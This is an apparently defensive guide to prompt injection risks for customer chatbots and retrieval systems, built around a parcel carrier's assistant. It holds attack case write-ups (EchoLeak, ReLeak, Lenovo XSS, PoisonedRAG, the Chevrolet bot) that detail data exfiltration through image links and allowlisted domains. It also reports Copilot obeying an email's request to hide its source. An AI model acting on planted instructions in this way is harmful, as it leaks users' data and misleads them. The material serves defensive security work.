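| Chat, direct injection | GPT-6 Astra | Average per query | 0.01% | OpenAI |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Browser | Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Graphical computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Graphical computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
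| Graphical computer use, with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Mixed, Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Mixed, Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Mixed, Gray Swan | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting but failed against most of them in another. Newer models' resistance also varies by setting. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining vulnerability on Gray Swan's benchmark was mostly in graphical computer use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted direct injection well but failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and external content.

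Attack success rates can differ greatly even between two kinds of message. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* lists success rates between 2% and 20% for five models when the attack came by email. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* lists 100% for the same five models. Fifteen cases is a small sample, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

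The carrier therefore can't apply a model's best published rate to its own assistant. The chat figure is the closest match for version A. Version C calls functions and reads delivery notes, which none of these tests covered. If the carrier had version C click through its old shipping software instead of calling functions, the assistant would have the same data and powers, but attacks would probably succeed more often.

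The carrier would find no rate for some models. VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic published results for four surfaces, OpenAI published a single score for one surface, and Google published none for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since added the Gray Swan results.

The safeguards developers put around a model also vary in how much protection they add. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards, and 1.4% with a later set. An operator buying a filter should ask for attack success rates with and without it, measured on the model the operator plans to use.

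### Repeated attempts

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts when the success rate is 1%. It assumes that the attempts are independent, but real attempts are not, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

Benchmarks often show fewer successful attacks than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Given the 4.7% rate for one attempt, the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

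This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest, for an average of 1%. A hundred attempts on each scenario would break nearly all of the weak ones and none of the others, for a total of about 10%, instead of the 63% expected if every scenario had a 1% rate. The lower total doesn't help an operator whose application is one of the weak ones.

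An attacker that learns from its attempts can do much better than the formula predicts. The model that Nasr and colleagues trained to attack Data Sentinel did badly at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that worked reliably. Its success rate over the early attempts would have been close to zero and almost useless for predicting the later results.

Attackers can also reuse a successful attack. If one delivery note gets past version C, the attacker can attach the same note to every parcel, and the same model will read it each time. The carrier could go a year without one succeeding and then have several hundred succeed in a day.

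For these reasons, a rate measured over many adaptive attempts on the right surface is better evidence than one calculated with the formula from a single-attempt rate.

### False alarms at high traffic

Detectors create work by flagging honest messages, and a test made up mostly of attacks won't show how much. Suppose the carrier's assistant receives 50,000 messages a day, of which 20 are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages will flag 18 attacks and about 500 honest messages, so fewer than 4% of its alarms are real. At two minutes per alarm, staff would spend about 17 hours a day reviewing them.

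Many legitimate customer service messages look suspicious to a detector. A customer who writes "ignore my last message, send it to my office" is changing a delivery, but the wording resembles a well-known form of injection. Raising the detector's threshold lets more of these messages through, along with more attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that many of their successful attacks looked like routine office notes, which a detector couldn't block without also blocking a lot of legitimate text.

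In the AgentDojo tests, PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely, but the agent completed only 39% of its tasks, down from 74%. PromptGuard barely reduced task completion, but it also stopped almost no attacks. Adding more detectors doesn't avoid this trade-off, because their false alarms add up. Three detectors that each wrongly flag a different 1% of messages will together flag 3%, and the researchers' attacks still got through when they combined several detectors.

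The harm from false alarms depends partly on how the software responds to them. If it ends the conversation, 500 customers a day lose their help. If it only switches off refunds for that conversation, most of them won't notice, so the carrier can use a more sensitive detector.

Spotlighting raises no alarms, but it can make a model less useful. It cut the task completion rate of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, from 57% to 39%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate barely changed. The carrier should measure this effect on its own model before turning spotlighting on.

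### Where a low rate is enough

The argument for using these defences everywhere is that they take little extra effort. A more resistant model protects every feature of an application at once, and the carrier has to choose some model anyway. Most of the malicious text that Google found on the web was unsophisticated, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against such opportunistic attacks. Narisetty and colleagues similarly note that the evidence shows these defences offer no guarantee, not that they always fail.

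For version A, a low rate of successful attacks may be good enough for the carrier. Each successful attack produces an embarrassing reply, so cutting the number of such replies by 90% removes roughly 90% of the harm.

The assessment changes if a single successful attack can cause an irreversible loss. Suppose version C could release a $50,000 shipment to a new address, and attackers made 1,000 attempts a year. If each attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, the single-attempt rate reported for Opus 5, and the attempts were independent, the carrier would have an 86% chance of losing at least one shipment within the year.

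To bring that chance down to 1%, the carrier would need an attack success rate of about 0.001% per attempt, and a way to verify it. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent trials with no successful attacks, but Gray Swan's benchmark has only 1,810 attacks. Anthropic's browser result of zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of 2.3%. A larger test would still cover only the kinds of attack its designers thought of.

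Better models will reduce the number of incidents and may eventually make injection too much trouble for most attackers. But they are unlikely to be reliable enough for irreversible actions, and OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. For version C, the carrier should choose the most resistant model it can afford, add any filters that pass a test on its own traffic, and set its limits on refunds and redirects as if the model had no resistance to injection.

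## Customer chatbots

Version A of the parcel assistant is a pure example of a customer chatbot. The user is the only untrusted author, the model sees only what that user is allowed to see, and it cannot change anything. While those conditions hold, a successful injection only produces text for the user who requested it.

The chatbot's words can still damage the carrier's reputation, bind it legally, or run up its computing bill. They can also harm other people if a browser runs the text as code.

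### Whom words can harm

A company's reputation can suffer even if nobody attacks its chatbot. In spring 2026, social media posts claimed that McDonald's support bot would debug Python code for free. According to Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*, a source familiar with the matter said that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the screenshots were probably fraudulent. A month earlier, a nearly identical story had spread about Chipotle's bot, which a spokesperson said doesn't use generative AI. Controls on a model can't prevent forged screenshots, but complete logs let an operator check whether the exchange took place.

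Fast Company also describes a real case in which Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing and then listed places to get dangerous chemicals.

The best-known legal case involved no injection. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 to a man who had relied on its chatbot's incorrect fare information when booking a flight. The tribunal treated the error as negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

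That passenger believed the answer. Someone who had just told a bot to agree with everything would find it much harder to claim he relied on its reply, although the Air Canada decision doesn't settle the point. The bigger legal risk for version A is therefore probably an ordinary mistake in a reply to an honest customer. An attack detector wouldn't catch that mistake, but a control that keeps wrong prices out of replies covers both mistakes and attacks.

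A chatbot's replies can harm other people through the web page that displays them. If the site inserts a reply into the page unprocessed, the browser treats any markup in it as part of the page and may run it as code. This is cross-site scripting (XSS). It does little damage if the code runs only in the attacker's own browser, but much more if someone else opens the conversation.

The computing bill grows when people use a support bot as a free general assistant. Nik Kale of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, estimates in remarks quoted on SoylentNews that a normal support exchange takes 200 to 300 tokens and a programming request more than 2,000. If the carrier pays $10 per million tokens, a thousand people each making one 2,000-token programming request a day would add a negligible $20 to its daily bill. A script that sent a million such requests would add $20,000. CIO's *AI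 token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) calls it a "denial of wallet" attack when someone runs up the bill deliberately.

### Which controls come first

Ordinary software can't do much about embarrassment, but it can limit much of the other harm even when the model has followed the attacker's instructions, so those limits should come first.

The easiest step is to decide what goes into the system prompt. In system prompt extraction, a user gets the model to reveal all or part of its instructions. These instructions are in the model's context window for every reply, so only its training keeps it from repeating them. An output filter can search replies for the exact wording, but it will miss a paraphrase or a translation.

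Extracting a chatbot's prompt does little harm if the prompt contains no secrets. In 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners extracted internal information from the chatbot of Eurostar, the cross-Channel rail company. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* lists the extraction among four weaknesses that the firm reported. A critical reply, *Eurostar chatbot analysis*, objects that the testers demonstrated no access to other users' data and no unauthorised action. The objection is fair about the extraction, since SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the bot had no connection to sensitive customer data. The extraction would have done much more harm if the prompt had contained a password or an unpublished discount code. The carrier should therefore put nothing in version A's prompt that it would not publish.

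The prompt shouldn't give the model authority either. An instruction such as "managers may approve a 20% discount" lets anyone ask for the discount by claiming to be a manager, and version A can't verify the claim.

The next step is to treat every reply as untrusted text. Before displaying a reply, software should escape it by replacing the characters that open markup with codes that the browser shows as ordinary characters. If the carrier wants bold text and bullet points, it can allow those formats and escape everything else. In case the escaping misses something, the site can also send browsers a content security policy, which lists the sources from which they may load scripts and images.

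Promises need similar treatment. When a customer asks what a 5 kg parcel costs, the model can write a placeholder that names the service, and software can fill in the price from the carrier's tariff table. Software can then reject any reply containing an amount of money that didn't come from the table, though this check can miss the word "free" or a number that is spelled out. For refunds and compensation, where a wrong promise is expensive, the model should only choose among paragraphs that the carrier's staff have written, although customers will find these answers a little stiff.

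A company can limit the bill by capping reply length, messages per session and daily spending. A cap of 500 tokens per exchange would cut the cost of the million requests from $20,000 to $5,000, and the daily cap would stop the requests well before the bill reached that amount. Caps that are too low would also cut off customers with complicated problems. CIO warns that locking down a bot can undermine the business case for it.

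Input filters and topic limits come after these steps because they will miss some attacks and block some honest customers. They are still the main defence against silly or offensive replies, which escaping and price tables don't prevent. How well they work depends partly on where they run. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that Eurostar's server properly validated only the most recent message in a conversation, leaving earlier ones open to manipulation. The carrier should keep the conversation on its own server and run the filter over all of it.

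Staff should also read a sample of conversations and take over those that the assistant can't handle. If they read 200 random conversations a day, they have an 87% chance of seeing a fault that affects one conversation in a hundred, but only about a 2% chance of seeing one that affects one in ten thousand. Random samples are good for finding common wrong answers, but to find attacks, staff should start with conversations that the filter flagged or that ran unusually long.

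### The Chevrolet dealership

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was looking at cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville when he noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. He asked the chatbot for a Python script, and it wrote one. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that his screenshots spread and other people joined in. Some posed as the dealership's manager, according to The Decoder, and one got the bot to offer a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for a dollar and confirm that the offer was legally binding.

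Fullpath, the company that supplied the bot, shut it down on that dealer's site. In the blog post *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Fullpath's chief executive, Horwitz (2023), counts 3,000 attempts to make the bot say silly things and claims that 99% of them failed. Business Insider saw some of the logs and confirmed that the bot had often refused, but didn't verify the percentage. About a day after the first reports, reporters at The Autopian couldn't reproduce the screenshots because the similar bots they found refused anything unrelated to cars (*Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords, Gave Free Access To ChatGPT*). Horwitz does acknowledge the script, a poem and the one-dollar car.

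If his figures are right, about 30 attempts succeeded, enough to make the story go viral. One widely shared screenshot can embarrass a company more than thousands of silly replies that nobody shares, so blocking 99% of attempts doesn't necessarily reduce the embarrassment by the same proportion.

A topic limit would have stopped the script and the poem but not the Tahoe offer, because a dealership's bot should discuss the price of a Tahoe. Taking prices from the dealer's stock list would have stopped that offer. The bot had no authority to sell a car, so the dealer didn't lose one. Business Insider says the offer wasn't binding, although no court considered it.

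### When staff open the transcript

Handing a conversation to staff is an oversight control, but it also puts the attacker's text in front of a second reader with much greater access. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) showed how this could go wrong with Lena, Lenovo's support bot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

The researchers sent Lenovo's chatbot one message of about 400 characters, asking for a laptop's specifications and telling the bot to format its answer so that a browser would treat part of it as code. Lenovo's server saved the answer in the conversation history. The researchers then asked for a human, and when a support agent opened the chat, the agent's browser ran the code and sent the agent's session cookie to a server the researchers controlled. Websites use session cookies to recognise browsers that have already logged in, so an attacker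 with this one could enter the support system as that agent without a password, and perhaps read other customers' chats.

Cybernews suggests that an attacker might also have been able to run system commands and reach other computers, but its researchers demonstrated only the cookie theft and didn't try the rest. Lenovo acknowledged the flaw and fixed it.

Escaping the bot's reply in the support agent's tool would have stopped the attack, even if the attacker fully controlled the bot. Cybernews recommends this along with strict limits on the characters users may type. Those limits are a weaker defence here, because a model can write markup from a description in plain words. A more resistant model might have refused, but Lenovo would still have depended on it to refuse every time.

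Version A is no longer a pure case once its transcripts appear in a tool where staff can see customer accounts. The staff tool, which another team probably built years earlier, may not escape replies correctly even if the public chat window does. The carrier has to check every place that displays a transcript, including email notifications and analytics dashboards.

### Where Cisco's advice differs

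To protect chatbots against injection, Cisco recommends input validation, output filtering, a strictly scoped system prompt, topic enforcement and fewer places that accept outside prompts. It also recommends rate limits, logging and access control, and warns that prompts alone can't prevent all misuse. An operator who did all of this would have a reasonably safe chatbot.

Cisco describes a chatbot's system prompt as valuable intellectual property that should stay hidden from users, and recommends placing the chatbot behind an "AI firewall or filter". That makes sense for a company that has spent months on its prompt and doesn't want competitors to have it. But a filter only makes the prompt harder to extract, so using one doesn't justify keeping a password or discount code in the prompt.

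Cisco's advice also uses "output filtering" more narrowly, to mean stopping harmful responses from reaching the user, and its chatbot section doesn't mention escaping markup. A filter that looked for offensive or confidential text might well have passed Lena's answer, which consisted of laptop specifications and a broken image. Escaping doesn't depend on judging whether a reply is harmful.

The best argument for Cisco's emphasis is that Rufus listed places to get dangerous chemicals. Escaping the output would still have displayed the list, and checking it against a price table would not have flagged it. Filters deserve more money and attention when a bot serves children or answers medical questions. The carrier's assistant is less exposed, because few people ask a parcel company for harmful information, and those who do can usually find it elsewhere.

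### Memory between sessions

Adding customer memory to version A creates little new risk if each memory belongs to one account and one person uses that account, because an attacker can plant text only in his own future conversations. But many accounts have several users. If ten employees share a merchant's account, one of them could plant an instruction that changes what the assistant later tells the other nine.

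*Pwn the Enterprise*, a collection of attack demonstrations, includes one in which a memory planted in ChatGPT leads it to persuade the victim to do something foolish. The victim did not write the attack, so the first condition of the pure case no longer holds.

Cisco recommends access controls, encryption and data validation for stored memory. Encryption protects the store from intruders but not from planted text that the assistant itself saves through the normal route. Validation helps if the carrier restricts what the assistant can save, for example to a preferred depot and a language chosen from fixed lists. A free-text summary of the last conversation leaves room for an instruction. If the carrier pools memories across customers so that the assistant can learn from them, any customer can write text that reaches all the others, which is the same problem as poisoned documents in a retrieval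 system.

### A chatbot with one function

Filters on messages and replies leave a gap when a chatbot can also use tools. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* describes a demonstration in which the security researcher Sharbat got a customer-service agent to email him the contents of a customer database. He noted that such systems often filter input and output, "but there's no filter between the LLM and its tools."

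An attacker can exploit even a modest function. At the DEF CON security conference in 2026, Inti De Ceukelaire of Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, presented flaws in customer-service chatbots that had earned him more than $50,000. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes one that used a common feature, emailing the customer a transcript. De Ceukelaire forged a sender address so that a bot treated him as a genuine customer, then got it to send what amounted to a phishing email from the company's own support mailbox. The carrier could avoid this by sending transcripts only to an address that the logged-in customer has confirmed, or by offering a download, which needs no email function.

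The largest case of 2026 involved an AI support tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Attackers gave the tool a target's username and an email address of their own, and the system sent them a way to reset the password. They could then log in if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication. The Indian Express' *How hackers used Meta’s own AI to break into Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that the compromised accounts included those of the Obama White House and the retailer Sephora.

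The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) reports a total of 20,225 people affected. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes its count for the state as an upper bound because the real owners may have requested some of the resets. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites a higher New York Times figure of about 34,000 users affected, roughly 20,000 of whom had their accounts compromised.

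The Indian Express calls the attack a prompt injection. Meta says the AI tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path, which didn't check that the email address belonged to the account. Meta has an interest in blaming an ordinary bug, but its explanation fits what the attackers did. They didn't need to override any instructions, because asking for a reset link was a normal use of the tool.

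Either way, the missing control was architectural. The function should have sent reset links only to the address on file, whatever the model requested. An input filter would probably have done little, since the attackers' messages resembled those of people who were really locked out. Monitoring could have shortened the incident, which began on 17 April and went undiscovered by Meta until 31 May. No reset links should have gone to unregistered addresses, so an alert on the first one would have been easy to justify.

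Meta switched the tool off the day it discovered the exploitation and plans to fix the address check before relaunching it. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that the company is also checking its other chatbots for the same problem.

The carrier can apply the same principle if it gives version A a single function that refunds the delivery fee on late parcels. The model should supply only a tracking number. Software then checks that the parcel belongs to the logged-in customer, that the scans show it arrived late, and that nobody has already refunded the fee. The software takes the amount from the payment record and returns it to the original card. A customer who hijacks this assistant can obtain only a refund that the carrier already owed. If the model instead chose the amount or the recipient, the carrier would need the stricter tool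 limits that agents require.

### The ranking for version A

The carrier should finish the first three steps before launch. It can tune the other two on real traffic.

1. **System prompt:** include only text that the carrier would be willing to publish, and give the model no power to grant discounts or exceptions.
2. **Replies:** escape them wherever anyone displays them, including the staff tool, and take prices and refund terms from the carrier's own records.
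3. **Usage caps:** limit reply length, messages per session and daily spending.
4. **Input filter and topic limit:** run both on the server over the whole conversation, and have the assistant decline a flagged request without ending the chat.
5. **Review and handover:** have staff read flagged conversations and a random sample, and let a person handle any request for compensation outside the standard terms.

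## Systems that answer from retrieved documents

With version A of the parcel assistant, whoever typed an injection also received the result. With version B, the attacker and the victim can be different people, because the assistant may retrieve one customer's ticket during another customer's session. The model then reads the attacker's text alongside information the attacker isn't allowed to see.

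### From document to answer

In the document preparation process Cisco describes, called ingestion, software parses each document into plain text, cuts the text into passages called chunks, and adds metadata such as a title or date. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers.

When a customer asks a question *Q*, the software embeds the question too and scores every chunk *T* against it. A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

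score(*Q*, *T*) = *f*(*Q*) · *f*(*T*)

Here *f* is the embedding model. The software pastes the *k* highest-scoring chunks into the context window, and the language model answers from them.

Most outside text enters at ingestion, in the body of a ticket or in a subject line that becomes metadata. The later steps can make it more dangerous. Parsing strips formatting, so white text on a white page reaches the model as ordinary text, even though the employee who approved the page never saw it. Chunking can separate a claim from the words "the caller says that", so the claim looks like a fact. The retrieval score measures how closely text resembles the question, not whether it is trustworthy, so an attacker who can guess what customers ask can write text that the search will find.

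An attack can also arrive with the question. The Next Web describes SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search that the security firm Varonis disclosed in 2026. One click on a crafted microsoft.com link could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files. Checking the indexed documents wouldn't have stopped the attack, because it came in the link.

### False content

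Suppose a ticket states that customers can pay customs fees by phone and gives the attacker's number. A customer asks how to pay the fees, and version B passes on the number. Detectors, spotlighting and trained resistance don't help, because the ticket contains no instruction.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) measured how easily an attacker can do this. The researchers picked 100 factual questions from each of three public collections. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and planted five short texts that supported it. One part of each text resembled the question, so that the search would find the text, and another part made the false claim. In the version of the attack shown below, the attacker couldn't see the database or query the search or the model. The model was Google's PaLM 2, and the search returned five chunks per question. For comparison, the researchers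 also planted texts that simply instructed the model to give the wrong answer.

| Database | Honest texts | Success with false content | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 97% | 62% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 91% | 71% |

The size of the database gave almost no protection, because planted texts compete only with legitimate texts on the same subject. Planted false content worked better than planted instructions, partly because the search retrieved it more often on the Natural Questions dataset.

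The test did favour the attacker in one respect, because the five planted texts could fill all five places for retrieved chunks. For Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five chunks that the model read were planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) criticises PoisonedRAG for working only when the retrieved chunks include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. It proposes a successor, CorruptRAG, which is meant to be more practical and can also affect related questions that the attacker didn't target.

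PaLM 2 is an old model, and current models may be better at detecting when two sources disagree, but only if the retrieved chunks include an honest source. The carrier can make this more likely by limiting how many chunks may come from one author, although an attacker can open several accounts.

Zou and colleagues tried rewording the question and flagging texts with unusual wording, and found both defences insufficient. *RevPRAG* (2024) checks the model's internal activations for signs of poisoning while it answers, but an operator that rents a closed model can't see those activations.

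Cisco recommends telling the model to answer only from the retrieved documents and to indicate when they don't contain the answer. This reduces invented answers, but it may make false content more effective because it also tells the model to prefer a planted text to anything it learned in training. The carrier should probably still follow the advice, since no model learned the carrier's current refund rules in training, but the system's answers will then depend more on who wrote the documents.

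### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. They named the attack EchoLeak. It is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10 in the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025).

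*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The victim only has to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email.

Microsoft's Copilot searched employees' mailboxes, so anyone who emailed an employee could add text to what it read. Microsoft ran a classifier to detect injections, but an attack email got past it by reading like a request to the employee and never mentioning an AI. The email was also long and covered many ordinary office subjects, so different chunks of it matched different questions.

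When the employee asked about one of those subjects, the search put part of the email into the context window with internal documents, and no control kept the two apart. The model followed the email's instructions, selected the most sensitive information in the context window, and wrote it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the organisation directed the model to the organisation's internal data.

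Copilot's output filter removed links to outside sites, but it recognised only the usual link syntax, and the attack used a different one. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers replaced it with an image, which a browser loads automatically.

Microsoft's content security policy was the last barrier. It let the browser load images only from a list of nearly 30 entries, some of which covered every subdomain of a site. One of the approved addresses belonged to a Teams service that would fetch any address it was given. The browser sent the data to Microsoft, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server forwarded it to the attacker.

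Copilot could have cited the email as a source, which might have alerted the employee. But the email contained a request that the reader not mention it, and Copilot complied. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study based on public material, the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025 and published its advisory on 11 June. Its record of the flaw, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, tags the affected service as one that only the vendor hosts, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. He also said Microsoft had confirmed that no customers were affected.

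Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind, while Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products and another case of the lethal trifecta. An earlier flaw in the same product supports Willison's reading. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 attack in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and put what it found into a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. EchoLeak's main advance was that it worked without the user clicking anything.

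Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed by design if Copilot had never used email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. Yet they mark a similar measure as failing to stop the leak in their table of defences. The argument in their text is more convincing, because a model can't follow instructions in an email it never reads, and the table is only a prediction, since they ran no experiments.

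### The same weakness in 2026

The same research team, now part of Cato Networks, tested Copilot again in 2026. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, reported three more zero-click leaks that December. All of them began with an email, and Microsoft's injection defences missed all three. They differed in how the data got out:

- **Images:** Copilot put the data into an image address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched it. Bing's domains were already on the approved list that Ravia published in 2025.
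- **Files:** Copilot created a document containing a link, and Microsoft's background software followed the link. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that this could happen after the chat had ended.
- **Code:** Copilot ran a program that sent the data straight to an outside server, although Microsoft's documentation said that the environment blocked outbound traffic.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers used AI agents to generate and test the malicious prompts. Microsoft patched the flaws between September and November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. Cato sells security products, so it has an interest in concluding that Microsoft has made "too little progress", but three new vulnerabilities in the same product are strong evidence for that conclusion.

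Closing an outbound channel stops only leaks that use it. Each new feature may add another channel, and Copilot could now write files and run code. The parcel carrier has an easier task than Microsoft because version B only needs to show text.

### Who may write to the index

The strongest control is to keep outsiders' text out of the index. If only the carrier's own staff can add or edit help pages, an attacker has to compromise an employee's account to tamper with those pages. To protect the index, Cisco recommends access controls, audit trails and cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change whenever a file does. Hashes reveal that someone altered a page after approval, but they don't help with a ticket that was already malicious when it arrived.

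Some outsiders have to contribute to the documents that the system retrieves. Merchants, for example, supply their own shipping terms to a parcel carrier. The carrier's software should retrieve a merchant's terms only when the customer has a parcel from that merchant, so that a dishonest merchant can mislead only its own customers.

Cisco also recommends that the application have read-only access to the database. Version B could accidentally break this rule if the carrier's software saved each finished chat as a new ticket. A hijacked reply would then enter the index and could steer later conversations.

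Keeping tickets out of the shared index does make some answers unavailable. Suppose staff discovered that one model of parcel locker rejects codes starting with zero, and recorded this only in a ticket. Version B could no longer retrieve this for the next customer. Staff can write up such findings as help pages, but that takes time and they will miss some.

### Searching with the customer's own permissions

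With permission-aware retrieval, each chunk carries a record of who may read it, and the search considers only chunks that the user may read. Ordinary software has to apply this rule, because instructing the model to apply it would rely on the model's trained resistance to prompt injection.

The software should filter out other customers' tickets before it ranks the matches. If a customer has three tickets among two million, the five best matches from the whole store will rarely include any of hers, so filtering after ranking would usually leave her with no answer. Cisco lists response caching, which reuses an earlier reply to save time, as a common component of these systems. Cached replies need the same restriction, because a reply that contains one customer's address must never go to another customer.

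This control prevents an attacker from asking for someone else's data, but planted text can still cause the victim's own data to leak. Suppose a merchant uses version B to manage several hundred deliveries. A stranger emails the carrier about one of the merchant's parcels and hides instructions in the message. The carrier's software then adds the message to the merchant's tickets, which the merchant is allowed to read.

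On Friday the merchant asks which deliveries failed that week. The search returns the stranger's message and several tickets with customers' names and addresses. The merchant is allowed to see all of them, so every permission check passes. The model then follows the stranger's instructions and writes the addresses into an image link, which the merchant's browser loads. EchoLeak worked the same way, using data the employee was allowed to read.

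Permissions still limit the damage. An attacker who plants a message in one merchant's account can get some of that merchant's addresses, but not other merchants', and has to plant a message in each account he wants to steal from.

Permissions also go out of date. If the index copies them every night, an employee whom the merchant removes at noon can keep searching the merchant's tickets until the next copy. The carrier can prevent this by checking each retrieved chunk against the live account system, though this slows the answer.

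The live permissions are sometimes wrong too. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* explains that Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to view, but old sharing settings, public links and overly broad groups often give them more access than anyone intended. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says in the article that companies used to rely on friction to deter curious employees, but agents "don't get frustrated or tired".

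Bargury compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to Whac-a-Mole and recommends focusing on detection and fast response. A large company with decades of shared folders may have little choice but to do this. The carrier can restrict access more easily because its tickets already have account numbers that software can filter on. Detection also comes too late for a home address, because nobody can take it back once it has leaked.

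### Separating sources by trust

To stop the leak in the merchant's account, the carrier has to keep the stranger's message out of any context window that contains the customers' addresses. Reddy and Gujral propose dividing sources into trust tiers and drawing each answer from a single tier. The system would use internal sources by default and outside text only when the user asked for it.

In version B, the system would answer questions about refund rules only from help pages, and questions about a customer's own case only from that customer's tickets. But a single tier for all tickets would be too broad, because it would include both the stranger's message and the addresses. The carrier has to separate what the account holder wrote from what third parties sent. Even then, the account holder may have pasted someone else's email into a ticket.

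Some legitimate questions need both tiers. If a customer asks whether the carrier followed its own rules in handling her claim, the answer depends on both her ticket and the refund policy. The carrier could make two model calls, one for each source, and have ordinary software display the answers separately. This is clumsy but keeps the sources apart. If another model merged the answers, text from the ticket could influence that model. Information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from, is more precise, but it is more than version B needs.

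Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. They acknowledge that restricting it this way makes Copilot less useful, since it may ignore relevant information.

### Links, images and files

A leak needs an outbound channel even if every earlier control has failed, so blocking that channel protects against planted text from any source. The simplest way to do this is to display no links or images the model writes. Amazon did this with its Q assistant for businesses after researchers found a similar leak, according to *Trust No AI*.

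Customers benefit from links to help pages. Ordinary software can add these from the list of pages the search returned. The model never has to write an address, so it can't hide data in one.

A list of approved sites is weaker. EchoLeak got through such a list because an approved site forwarded requests elsewhere. Operators that need a list should follow Reddy and Gujral's advice to approve only the sites the application needs, not whole families of subdomains, and to strip added data from the ends of links. They should also check whether any approved address can redirect requests or fetch content for someone else. The same rules must apply to files the assistant creates and to every program that opens or previews them.

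Cisco's retrieval section doesn't discuss links or images. It recommends filtering replies for sensitive data, but this would work poorly in the merchant's case. The harm comes from where the browser sends the addresses, and a filter that blocked them would also block legitimate answers, since the merchant is entitled to see them.

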